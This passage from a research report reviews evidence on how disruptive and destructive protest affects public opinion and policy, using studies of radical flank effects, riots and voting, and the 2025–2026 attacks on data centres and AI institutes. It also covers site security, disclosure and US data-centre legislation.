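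Luders's cost model predicts the same result. The fires were expensive for the owners of individual masts but did little damage to a national network, while abandoning 5G would have meant writing off large investments. Many of the burned masts had no 5G equipment, which further reduced the pressure to abandon 5G.

All these differences point the same way, so this one comparison cannot show which mattered most.

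The fires may have made lawful opponents of 5G less credible. ISPreview, a website about the broadband industry, commented in April 2020 that before the pandemic one could at least understand people who feared 5G, however unfounded their fears. The 15 governments mentioned vandalism and disinformation together in their letter, but also distinguished people with sincere worries. This is thin evidence of a negative radical flank effect, and the Covid-19 theory would probably have embarrassed the more cautious critics of 5G even if nobody had burned a mast.

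## Experiments and data on how disruptive protest changes opinion and policy

Historians cannot rerun the GM controversy without the crop destruction, but experimenters can test the effects of destructive protest on a small scale. They give some people a report of a peaceful protest and others a report of a destructive one, then compare their answers. Other researchers have polled the public before and after real protests, or compared how people voted near riots and far away from them. The findings look contradictory, mostly because the researchers measured different things. Some asked whether people liked the protesters, some asked whether people supported the cause or a more moderate group, and a few looked at votes.

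### Support for the protesters and for the cause

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how Americans react to "extreme" protest, meaning action that people see as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total (Dolan, 2020, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*). The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six, participants supported a movement less if it used extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less.

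Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* reports that protesters lost support even among people who shared their politics. Conservatives supported anti-abortion activists less after reading that they had blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals supported demonstrators less after reading that they had stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event. In the paper's pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they expected such tactics to increase public support.

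A larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, tested how a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens responded to descriptions of a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger for more extreme actions.

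Two studies from 2025 found no such damage to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments by Nylund and colleagues with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either peaceful rallies or protests in which activists blockaded and spray-painted property. The harsher tactics reduced support for the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. In a German survey experiment on road blockades, Joly likewise found that people disliked the tactic but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals.

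These results conflict with the French ones less than they seem to. "No significant change" means only that any change was too small to distinguish from chance. The French sample was more than 15 times as large as Nylund's British one, so it could reveal much smaller changes. Extreme protest clearly makes the protesters less popular, and it probably damages their cause too, though less.

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that such experiments expose everyone to a protest, whereas in reality an extreme protest reaches far more people than a peaceful one. An action that persuades a smaller share of its viewers could therefore still persuade more people in total.

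Ozden is right about the coverage. Just Stop Oil, a small British group that disrupted traffic, sporting events and museums from 2022 to 2025, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In April 2023 another group, Extinction Rebellion, held a march in London with at least a hundred times as many people as any Just Stop Oil protest. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that Just Stop Oil still got more press coverage that month. But wide coverage wins supporters only if it makes the average viewer more sympathetic. The French participants became less sympathetic than the control group, and if viewers react that way, wider coverage loses more support. Ozden's objection is stronger as a point about the political agenda, since these experiments cannot show whether a protest gets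 people to discuss an issue they would otherwise have ignored.

### When a moderate ally gains

The first evidence for a positive radical flank effect came from donations. According to Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations in the 1960s as more radical ones became active. It is hard to tell from such figures whether the radical activity or the support for moderates came first, because radicals may also adopt harsher tactics when moderates are already winning the public's attention.

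In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the groups. In their first experiment, 1,116 people recruited online read about two animal rights organisations. Some read that the first organisation held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic and the entrances to meat producers' offices, doused streets and delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers or producers. Everyone then read the same description of a second organisation, which demonstrated peacefully outside factory farms. Participants rated their support for each on a seven-point scale.

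| Average support for | If the first group was peaceful | If the first group was radical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first group | 3.94 | 2.99 | −0.95 |
| Its moderate ally | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.24 |

Support for the first group was almost a full point lower when it used radical tactics, and support for its ally was about a quarter of a point higher, although nothing about the ally had changed. Participants saw the ally as less radical by comparison and identified with it more, which Simpson and colleagues think explains the added support.

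The gain was real but small. Ratings of the ally had a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, of about 1.7 points, so the gain was about 0.14 standard deviations. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about radicals would rate the ally higher about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

A second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, gave almost the same result. The radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73.15 on a 100-point scale, compared with 69.31 when the other group was peaceful. The gain was again about 0.14 standard deviations. Support for climate policies did not fall, but Simpson and colleagues did not report that it rose either.

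The design probably favoured this result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easy to see, and Simpson and colleagues accept that people might lump the groups together if more time passed. No opponent in the experiment tried to blame the moderates for what the radicals had done, as a real opponent might. The experiment also compared moderates paired with a radical group to moderates paired with a peaceful one, so it did not test whether the moderates would have done better alone.

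Other researchers have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles about a campaign. The British campaign opposed a university's cuts to sustainable catering (485 participants), and the American one opposed fracking for oil and gas (455 participants). In the British experiment, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the American one, it instead reduced support for the radicals. The large French experiment found no radical flank effect.

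Chenoweth and Schock studied armed groups that operated alongside mass nonviolent campaigns. Simpson and colleagues list their work among the studies that found no evidence of an effect in either direction. In an earlier comparison of campaigns worldwide, Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53 per cent of the time and violent ones about 26 per cent. This gap may exaggerate the effect of the tactics, because people may be more likely to take up arms against governments that are already less likely to concede. Campaigns for sweeping political change also differ from disputes over how to regulate one technology.

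### Polling around real protests

Protests by Just Stop Oil let researchers test the radical flank effect outside an experiment. From 7 to 11 November 2022, the group's members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above the road. The polling company YouGov had questioned 1,741 people on 4 November, and questioned 1,415 of them again within ten days of the last blockade. Social Change Lab designed the surveys, and Ostarek and colleagues published the results in 2024.

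Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Increased awareness had no comparable link with support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, but well within the range of chance.

The UN climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and could have raised support for Friends of the Earth by itself. Social Change Lab replies that the conference would not explain why support rose more among people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil. But its figures suggest that the blockade accounts for only part of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each additional point went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third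 of the actual increase of 0.06. Even that third is uncertain, because people who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both the blockade and the climate.

Other polls show the same split between opinion of the protesters and opinion of their cause. In autumn 2021 the group Insulate Britain also blocked the M25. Within three weeks, support for the group fell from 25 to 18 per cent and opposition rose from 59 to 72 per cent (Haigh 2021, *Eco-mob's M25 protests opposed by almost three quarters of Brits*). In spring 2022 YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people before, during and after a wave of climate protests, and Social Change Lab found no loss of support for climate policies.

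Surveys that ask people how a protest affected them find more negative effects. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 per cent of Americans said that disruptive but nonviolent protest reduced their support for climate action, while 13 per cent said that it increased it. These answers are weak evidence that opinions changed. Among Republicans, 69 per cent reported reduced support, but many of them may have had little support to lose. Saying that a protest has put you off is also an easy way to express annoyance with it.

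Backlash may not last, either. In 2023 the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that people who had heard about the protest had worse attitudes towards animals soon afterwards, but that this link had disappeared six months later. Most of the studies above surveyed people within minutes or weeks, whereas the French ban on GM maize took more than a decade.

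### Riots and votes

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, when the Democrats were the party closer to the civil rights movement. He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties that had none nearby. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow attributes the difference to newspapers, which wrote about rights after peaceful protests and about riots and disorder after violent ones.

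Wasow used rainfall as an instrumental variable to check whether violence had simply broken out in places where the Democrats were going to lose votes anyway, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil to study threshing machines. Rain keeps people off the streets, but a wet week in April should not otherwise change how a county votes in November. He looked at the week after the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, when violent protests broke out across the country. He estimated that these protests reduced the Democratic vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90 per cent white. Rainfall earlier or later that month, when there were few protests, had no significant link with the vote.

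Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the 137 violent protests that followed Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations. That result depends on assuming that every vote Humphrey lost because of the violence went to Nixon, though a third candidate, George Wallace, was also running.

Enos, Kaufman and Sands reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about Los Angeles. In 1992 a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten a Black motorist, Rodney King, and the riot that followed left 54 people dead and caused more than $1 billion in damage. The three researchers compared votes on similar ballot measures before and after the riot, according to Political Science Now's *Shocks to the local political system*. UC Merced's *Sands in the American Political Science Review* (2019) reports that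 they found a marked liberal shift in support for funding public education.

The verdict alone could have made voters more sympathetic, even without the riot. But people throughout California had heard the verdict, and The Monkey Cage's *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (2018) reports that voters outside Los Angeles did not increase their support for school spending. Within the city, support rose most in the areas closest to the riot. The verdict may still have mattered more to Angelenos, since the case involved their own police. Record numbers of them, especially Black residents, registered to vote immediately afterwards, so some of the shift probably came from new voters rather than from people who changed their minds.

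Both studies can be right, because they measured different votes. Wasow looked at presidential votes among mostly white voters up to 100 miles away, while Enos, Kaufman and Sands looked at votes on local school funding within the same city. A voter could want better schools for a troubled neighbourhood and also a president who promised law and order. Distance seems to matter too, as it did in the English election of 1831, when only riots close to a constituency affected its result.

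Enos has warned against applying Wasow's findings directly to the present. He points out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics has changed since the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than in recent riots.

### Disruption, damage and injury

Much of this research combines acts that the law treats very differently. Feinberg and colleagues counted both traffic blockades and vandalism as extreme. The radicals in the second experiment by Simpson and colleagues damaged property and threw stones at cars, so it is unclear which put participants off. Wasow's main source on violent protest included any event with at least 30 people and some injury or damage, so a protest where windows were broken could fall into the same category as a riot in which people died.

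The French experiment separates disruption from damage most clearly. In it, damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists more than blockading transport did, but none of its four scenarios involved hurting anyone. The studies described here are therefore good evidence that sabotage is less popular than disruption, but they don't directly measure how much worse the public reaction becomes when somebody is injured.

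Public reaction to sabotage also depends on who is doing it and why. While Just Stop Oil was active, opponents of a charge on polluting vehicles in London were using electric saws to cut down the cameras that enforced it. Berglund and colleagues compared how the *Daily Mail*, a right-leaning newspaper, covered the two campaigns. The paper called the camera-cutters "activists" or "vigilantes" and quoted members of the public who considered them heroes. It used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on Just Stop Oil, whose members had mostly caused disruption rather than damage. The comparison covers only one newspaper, but it suggests that people can forgive the destruction of a technology they already resent.

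### From opinion to policy

The experiments described here record what people tell a researcher, usually about fictional groups, and none of them measures regulation itself. The Los Angeles study comes closer to measuring regulation because voters there decided directly on public spending.

In research on the American riots of the 1960s, the political scientist Richard Fording found that Black political violence led to higher welfare spending under certain conditions, while several other researchers linked unrest to higher spending on the police. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1968 a week after King's assassination, and conservative members added an anti-riot provision to it.

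Berglund and colleagues looked more directly at policy in their study of Just Stop Oil. They asked whether the group had turned the public against its demand or against climate activism, and whether it had harmed climate policy or led to more repression of protest.

Just Stop Oil probably helped to get oil and gas licences discussed. The number of British press articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after a surge in articles about the group. But in a small survey that July, 83 per cent of 250 people had heard of the group, and only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

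Public opinion moved against the demand during the same summer. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one, but by July more people opposed it. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the Conservative government, which was promoting new licences and whose energy secretary called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Conservative voters changed their minds most, which supports this explanation. But the government could use this attack only because Just Stop Oil was very unpopular, so the protests may have contributed indirectly. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had belonged to other climate groups that used civil disobedience.

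By February 2025 supporters of a ban on new licences again outnumbered opponents, and the new Labour government had adopted the ban as its policy. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it had achieved its demand and would end its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the group.

Just Stop Oil's effect on protest law is easier to trace, though the group did not start the push for stricter laws. In February 2022, before it became known, 63 per cent of the public supported parts of a bill that would criminalise tactics such as blocking roads. Conservative ministers later cited Just Stop Oil to justify anti-protest laws, and the police used those laws mainly against its members. In July 2024 a court sentenced five of them to between four and five years in prison.

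The public's view of such penalties depended on the question asked. In 2023 only 29 per cent chose prison as the most suitable punishment for nonviolent but disruptive protest. In a 2024 survey about the Just Stop Oil sentences, a majority approved of them. As with GM maize in France, Just Stop Oil's demand became policy while the law became stricter on its methods.

### Why new technologies may be different

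Most of this research concerns climate change, animals or race. The fracking experiment by Dasch and colleagues is the only one described here about a disputed technology, and none of the studies tested a protest or an attack against an AI company.

People already have firm views on climate change. The share of Britons worried about it stayed high and steady throughout Just Stop Oil's campaign. Willer and his co-authors think an extreme protest is unlikely to change opinion on a question that people have argued about for decades. Opinions about an unfamiliar technology may be easier to change, so a single attack could help or harm the cause more than these studies suggest.

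Moderates may also find it harder to benefit from radical protest. Social Change Lab suspects that the positive radical flank effect works best in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart. Friends of the Earth was a household name in Britain long before protesters climbed gantries over the M25. A group that most people first hear of in a news report about someone else's sabotage lacks that advantage.

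## Attacks on data centres and their protection, 2025 to 2026

Data centres house the servers on which companies train and run AI systems. Between November 2025 and November 2026, people sabotaged or occupied data-centre sites, power supplies and research institutes in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Canada. Many of them objected to war, surveillance or fossil fuels as much as to AI. None of these actions appears to have ended a project, but a year may be too short to tell, since the Swiss authorities took thirteen years to give up the nuclear plant at Kaiseraugst.

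### Meudon, Berlin and Pisa

In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, outside Paris, owned by the American company Equinix. According to Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026), the cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide because it believed the company worked with developers of AI weapons and surveillance systems for use in Gaza and at borders.

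An attack on Berlin's power supply at the start of 2026 hurt bystanders most, leaving 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without electricity. The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), an anarchist network, said it had wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and energy-intensive AI data centres. Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks since 2011 to the network. One of them, in 2024, stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days and cost several hundred million euros by Tesla's estimate.

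Earlier attacks had also hurt many people besides their intended targets. In Grenoble in 2022, saboteurs who said they were targeting two microchip companies cut power to thousands of people and hundreds of businesses. In 2025, an attack aimed at a technology park near Berlin blacked out tens of thousands of households for days. Like the 5G mast fires, such attacks harm people whose support the attackers would need.

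On 7 April 2026, attackers struck the building site of a new technology centre at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. The same day, others attacked the electricity supply of arms factories around Bourges in central France. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the links between technology, research and warfare.

Lubrano mentions no harm to bystanders at Meudon or Pisa and no decision to abandon either project. But his article appeared only five weeks after the Pisa attack, so the university could have changed its plans later. Officials had little to offer these groups in any case, because a stricter building permit would not address a complaint about war or surveillance.

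### The Microsoft site in Amsterdam

Activists returned several times to a site in Amsterdam where the British developer Pure DC is building a €1 billion data centre with three 85-metre towers. Microsoft will be the only tenant. The Dutch government banned new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, in 2022. But the permit application divided the project into three data centres, and the province approved each one separately, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*. Critics say this got round the ban.

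In June 2026, dozens of activists occupied and blocked the construction site of a data centre for Microsoft in Amsterdam. In July the climate group Extinction Rebellion claimed responsibility for sabotage there, which it hoped would delay construction. The group admitted that the sabotage was harsher than its usual actions but called it necessary, according to Drimble's *Extinction Rebellion saboteert bouwplaats datacenter voor Microsoft in Amsterdam* (2026). It argued that data centres and AI worsen the climate crisis, take people's jobs, steal content and have caused deaths, the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026) reported.

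The largest action came on 6 November, when a group called Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") led a new occupation of a Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam. Campaigners in several European countries were then demanding a moratorium on large data centres. Nathan Timmer, a member of the group, said that nobody needed the building and that it would serve only "AI slop", warfare, surveillance and genocide (BNN Bloomberg, *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam*, 2026). Pro-Palestinian activists also took part. Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud computing to the Israeli military (Gore-Langton, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, 2026).

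Police arrested 218 people and had released them all by the next day, according to Nieuws.nl's *Alle 218 demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026). The police accused the occupiers of forcing their way in and damaging the site, and said some were carrying property that was probably stolen. The data centre filed complaints of trespass, damage and burglary.

onvista's *Protest gegen Microsoft-Rechenzentrum in Amsterdam* (2026) reported that a more moderate group, Fossielvrij NL, had planned only to demonstrate outside the site. But Nieuws.nl named both groups as involved and then wrote that "the demonstrators" had broken in, a small example of how moderates can end up sharing the blame.

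Construction was still under way in November, four months after the sabotage. Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026) reports that nobody worked on the site on the day of the occupation, perhaps because of the protest. The campus already had power, permits and a tenant when Pure DC's *Pure Data Centres launches new Amsterdam data centre* (2025) announced it in December, so the activists arrived late, unlike the occupiers at Wyhl.

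Amsterdam restricted data centres before the sabotage. The city imposed a moratorium on new data centres and extensions in 2025, according to DutchNews.nl's *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (2026). The moratorium doesn't cover plans companies had already submitted, including one by Equinix in the south-east of the city. More than 500 people have joined a campaign against that plan, but the city says it would face legal action and penalties if it withdrew the permit.

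Walsh (2026), in *Google data centers face backlash over Finland forest clearances*, reports that a dispute over the felling of some 400,000 trees halted work at Google's data-centre sites in Finland and prompted environmental reviews. The halt may be brief, but the Amsterdam saboteurs are not known to have achieved as much.

### Montreal and other recent cases

Late on 15 September 2026, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, as Winnipeg Free Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reported. An AI summit was opening in the city, according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026). Vandals also damaged another AI company's building nearby. One slogan was "burn the data centers".

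*Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) presents the attack as the work of citizens whom politicians had ignored. But it mentions no claim of responsibility, and police arrested only one person, whom they released without conditions, so this motive is a guess. "Ransack" also exaggerates the damage, since police described only broken windows and graffiti. There is no known harm to bystanders or change in Mila's research.

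Other recent attacks are even harder to classify. On 23 September arsonists attacked a ground station in Poland belonging to the satellite internet network Starlink, and Turkish police later arrested 85 people, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. The station is not an AI facility, and the arrests do not establish why it was attacked. In Nepal, demonstrators angry about corruption and unemployment burned a data centre in 2025 that was not an AI facility either, disrupting internet access across the country.

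### How large is the threat?

Lubrano expects frequent low-level sabotage to continue, with occasional attacks on prominent people. He also admits that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists. Existing databases list many of them under labels such as "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" or "right-wing", and omit others. He wants researchers to reclassify the old records.

This gap weakens his conclusion that violence is escalating. He lists many recent incidents, but without a consistent count for earlier years, nobody can tell whether attacks have become more common or journalists have become more interested in them.

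Lubrano also cites figures from Europol, the EU's police agency. Left-wing and anarchist groups accounted for 46 per cent of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. These figures don't measure attacks on technology, because they include attacks that had nothing to do with it and leave out right-wing attacks on phone masts. A group's share can also rise just because other groups attacked less.

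The Soufan Center, an American security research group, warned in *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) that threats to sabotage data centres had multiplied over the past year and might soon lead to real attacks. It based the warning on online comments about new data centres and published it on 5 November, the same month as the Meudon arson. It also cited polls in which 61 per cent of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created and 57 per cent rated its risks to society as high.

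Six months later, the Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reported that sabotage was still the most common threat online and that violent comments were few but increasing. It gives no figures for the number of violent comments or their growth, so its warning is hard to check. The polls measure worry about AI and don't show how many people would be willing to attack it.

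The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, published a more theoretical assessment by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage in April 2026. He argues that when an AI system harms people, responsibility is spread so widely that they cannot tell whom to blame, so their anger may turn towards visible people and buildings. He also expects attackers to choose easier targets as prominent ones become better protected, which could put local officials at risk. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that his study does not try to predict how often such violence will happen.

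The Soufan Center believes its research supports the idea that targets shift, because some of the most threatening comments concerned local decisions about data centres. But people may threaten councillors simply because councillors approve the buildings. To show that targets had shifted, researchers would need evidence that attackers had first considered someone better protected. The Luddite case is a closer parallel, because the murder of William Horsfall followed the failed attack on William Cartwright's guarded mill. This is only one case, but it is a reason to judge protection by what happens across the whole region, not only at the guarded site.

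Lubrano also criticises a new American counter-terrorism strategy that makes far-left terrorism a priority. Anarchists have carried out many of the attacks, but so have eco-fascists and people with no clear ideology, and police who look only for left-wing groups would miss these other attackers. He and the Counter Extremism Project warn that treating lawful critics as extremists could radicalise some of them.

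### Secrecy, consent and inspection

Bayer complained that the locations of its GM trials were published, which shows why companies want secrecy. But a data centre with 85-metre towers is much harder to hide than a plot of maize.

Companies can more easily conceal who uses a building and what it consumes. Microsoft does not normally disclose tenancies like the one in Amsterdam, and confirmed that one only after the newspaper NRC asked. Greater secrecy might have deterred activists who object to Microsoft in particular, but it would have done little about the opposition to data centres in general, which the Equinix project also attracted.

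The EU already keeps some of this information from the public. The European Commission collects figures on the energy efficiency and water consumption of data centres. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had secured a clause that keeps the figures for individual sites secret. The clause applies even to requests under the EU's rules on access to documents or under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees access to environmental information. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* says the Commission copied the industry's wording. According to these accounts, the secrecy resulted from lobbying rather than fear of sabotage.

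Residents cannot give informed consent to a data centre unless they know who will run it, how much electricity and water it will use and how noisy it will be. Inspectors may need detailed building plans and records of what the computers do, but they can examine these in confidence.

Most of the information residents need about a data centre would be of little use to a saboteur. Knowing a site's annual water consumption would not help anyone attack it, so security is a poor reason to withhold the figure. Detailed plans and security arrangements could help an attacker, but residents can usually judge a project without them.

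The timing of disclosure is a harder trade-off. If a company announces a site early, neighbours can object while the council is still free to refuse, but saboteurs have more time to prepare. If it waits until it has its permits, it denies residents a real choice, and those who feel cheated may turn to direct action. British ministers faced a similar choice over GM crop trials and chose openness.

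Confidential inspection also requires the public to trust the inspectors. Publishing the inspectors' conclusions but not the underlying plans would let residents see whether an operator had kept its promises. The Counter Extremism Project goes further and recommends that operators disclose their energy and water demands as part of a transparent approval process.

### Guards, spare capacity and prosecution

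Guards have sometimes protected their sites, as at Cartwright's mill and Rothamsted's wheat field. In Amsterdam, the mayor had banned the November action, and police were there in large numbers. They stopped one group carrying tools on its way to the site, but others got in and occupied it. Police began clearing the site the same day, which shortened the occupation.

Force can also give opponents a new grievance. Police used batons and pepper spray, and Anke Bakker, the Party for the Animals' leader on the city council, said she wanted to raise the reports of police violence with the mayor. Joop's *Groot protest tegen bouw Microsoft-datacenter Amsterdam, ME gebruikt pepperspray* reports that she was at a supporting demonstration next to the site, so she already sided with the protesters, but her complaint shifted some attention from the break-in to police conduct.

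A company spending €1 billion on a building can afford guards more easily than a university can. Security costs may have helped reduce public institutes' share of European GM trials. If attacks like those in Pisa and Montreal continue, they could similarly weaken public AI research more than the companies many activists oppose.

Spare capacity limits the damage when prevention fails, as the extra fields did in the British farm-scale trials. Lubrano recommends more redundancy, meaning backup that keeps a service running when one part fails. A data centre's own backup protects its customers but does not help households in a blackout. Backup can also add to the protesters' original complaint. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* describes the November action as partly a protest against fossil-fuel generators at data centres.

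Prosecution has a weaker record, and the heavier French penalties of 2008 had little visible effect. A heavier sentence deters only people who expect to be caught. Police in Amsterdam arrested 218 people who had occupied a site in daylight, while police in Montreal arrested one person after a night attack by about ten. Harsher penalties would therefore probably fall mainly on open protesters, as they did on the volunteer reapers and Just Stop Oil.

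Better investigation might do more to deter secret attackers. The Counter Extremism Project notes that operators, utilities, contractors and local police may each hold only part of the relevant information, and recommends that they share it. It advises analysts to look for signs that someone is preparing an attack rather than for opposition to AI. That would also reduce the risk of putting peaceful campaigners under surveillance.

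### Talks with opponents

Some operators are trying to win over their neighbours. Microsoft held an information evening in December 2025 about expanding its data centre at Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam, and later planted trees there with the local council. The company said the tree planting showed wide support for the development. The attendees it listed represented the business park, the landscape architect, the municipality and Microsoft, so the event is poor evidence of what residents thought.

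An information evening also gives residents less influence than the committee at Colmar had over the vine trial. The dialogue at Colmar did not save the vines, but it won the scientists some defenders. Talks about data centres are unlikely to persuade the Vulkangruppe, but they might likewise reduce the number of people who sympathise with an attack.

Residents have most influence before a company receives its permit. Amsterdam has attached conditions to the Equinix project, such as using its waste heat to warm homes, but cannot easily cancel it. Once a company has its permit, talks can make a data centre less unpleasant to live beside, but they offer little to people who do not want it at all.

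Companies may also be the wrong ones to lead the talks. The Soufan Center found that opponents in Spain's Aragon region, where Amazon and Microsoft are building data centres, seemed angrier with elected officials than with the companies. It saw similar patterns in Finland, France, Chile and the Netherlands. A company can explain its plans and plant trees, but only a public authority can hear residents before deciding on a project and let them appeal afterwards.

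## Data-centre laws in 2026 and what brought them about

Until recently, American states competed for data centres by offering tax breaks. In 2026, most of their new data-centre bills dealt with the problems the centres cause. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new bills in state legislatures and Congress over twelve months. He also compared bills from the 2026 legislative sessions, some of which began in early 2025, with a set he had reviewed a year earlier. The share that would create or increase incentives fell from about 32 per cent (98 of 308) to 11 per cent (54 of 473). Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, but readers can check his count of incentives against the bills themselves.

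By the end of July, 47 bills had passed, about one in ten. Of these, 16 imposed new regulations on data centres, nine cut back existing incentives and 12 ordered studies or data collection. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025. Bernard doubts that modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much while AI companies depend on adding computing power.

State legislators treated data centres as large buildings that use a lot of water and electricity. Some bills limit the secrecy agreements that developers sign with officials, and others make developers set aside money to restore any site they abandon. Dislike of AI itself motivates some local activists, but Bernard found almost no sign of it in the state bills. It is more visible in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres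 until the country has comprehensive AI safety laws and labour protections.

### Local opposition and moratoria

Residents were organising before most of these bills existed. The best figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the research company 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and found at least 142 opposition groups in 24 states. They commonly complained about higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Fortune (2026) reported 396 groups by the end of 2025, and Data Center Watch counted 833 in 49 states by the end of March 2026.

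Another Fortune (2026) article reports that only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. Local effects could still matter, because most people live far from any data centre and may fear that the next one will be close.

Opponents blocked or delayed projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*. In the first quarter of 2026 the total was about $130 billion for at least 75 projects, the most in any quarter up to then, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. It fell to $68 billion for 45 projects in the following quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

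These totals make the opposition look more effective than it was. Of the $64 billion in the first report, $46 billion was for projects that were delayed, not cancelled. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, points out that trouble getting electricity is another big reason for delays. Data Center Watch also sells detailed reports on political risk, so it has some interest in the risk looking large.

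By the end of March, legislators had proposed statewide moratoria on data centres in 14 states, with support from both parties. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it in April. By late September, New York's governor had launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, and Cleveland's council had approved a temporary pause. Data Center Watch (2026) observed in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that some governments were now adopting restrictions before any developer had proposed a project.

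### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress moved more slowly and asked for less. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct states to consider, but not require them to adopt, a rule making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need so that other customers don't have to. The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

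The House bill stalled in the Senate because some Democrats wanted something stronger. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026) reports that Senator Martin Heinrich blocked it the next day, saying it did not go far enough. His own bill would require large users to finance the infrastructure. *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026) reports that Democrats blocked the House bill again on 30 September.

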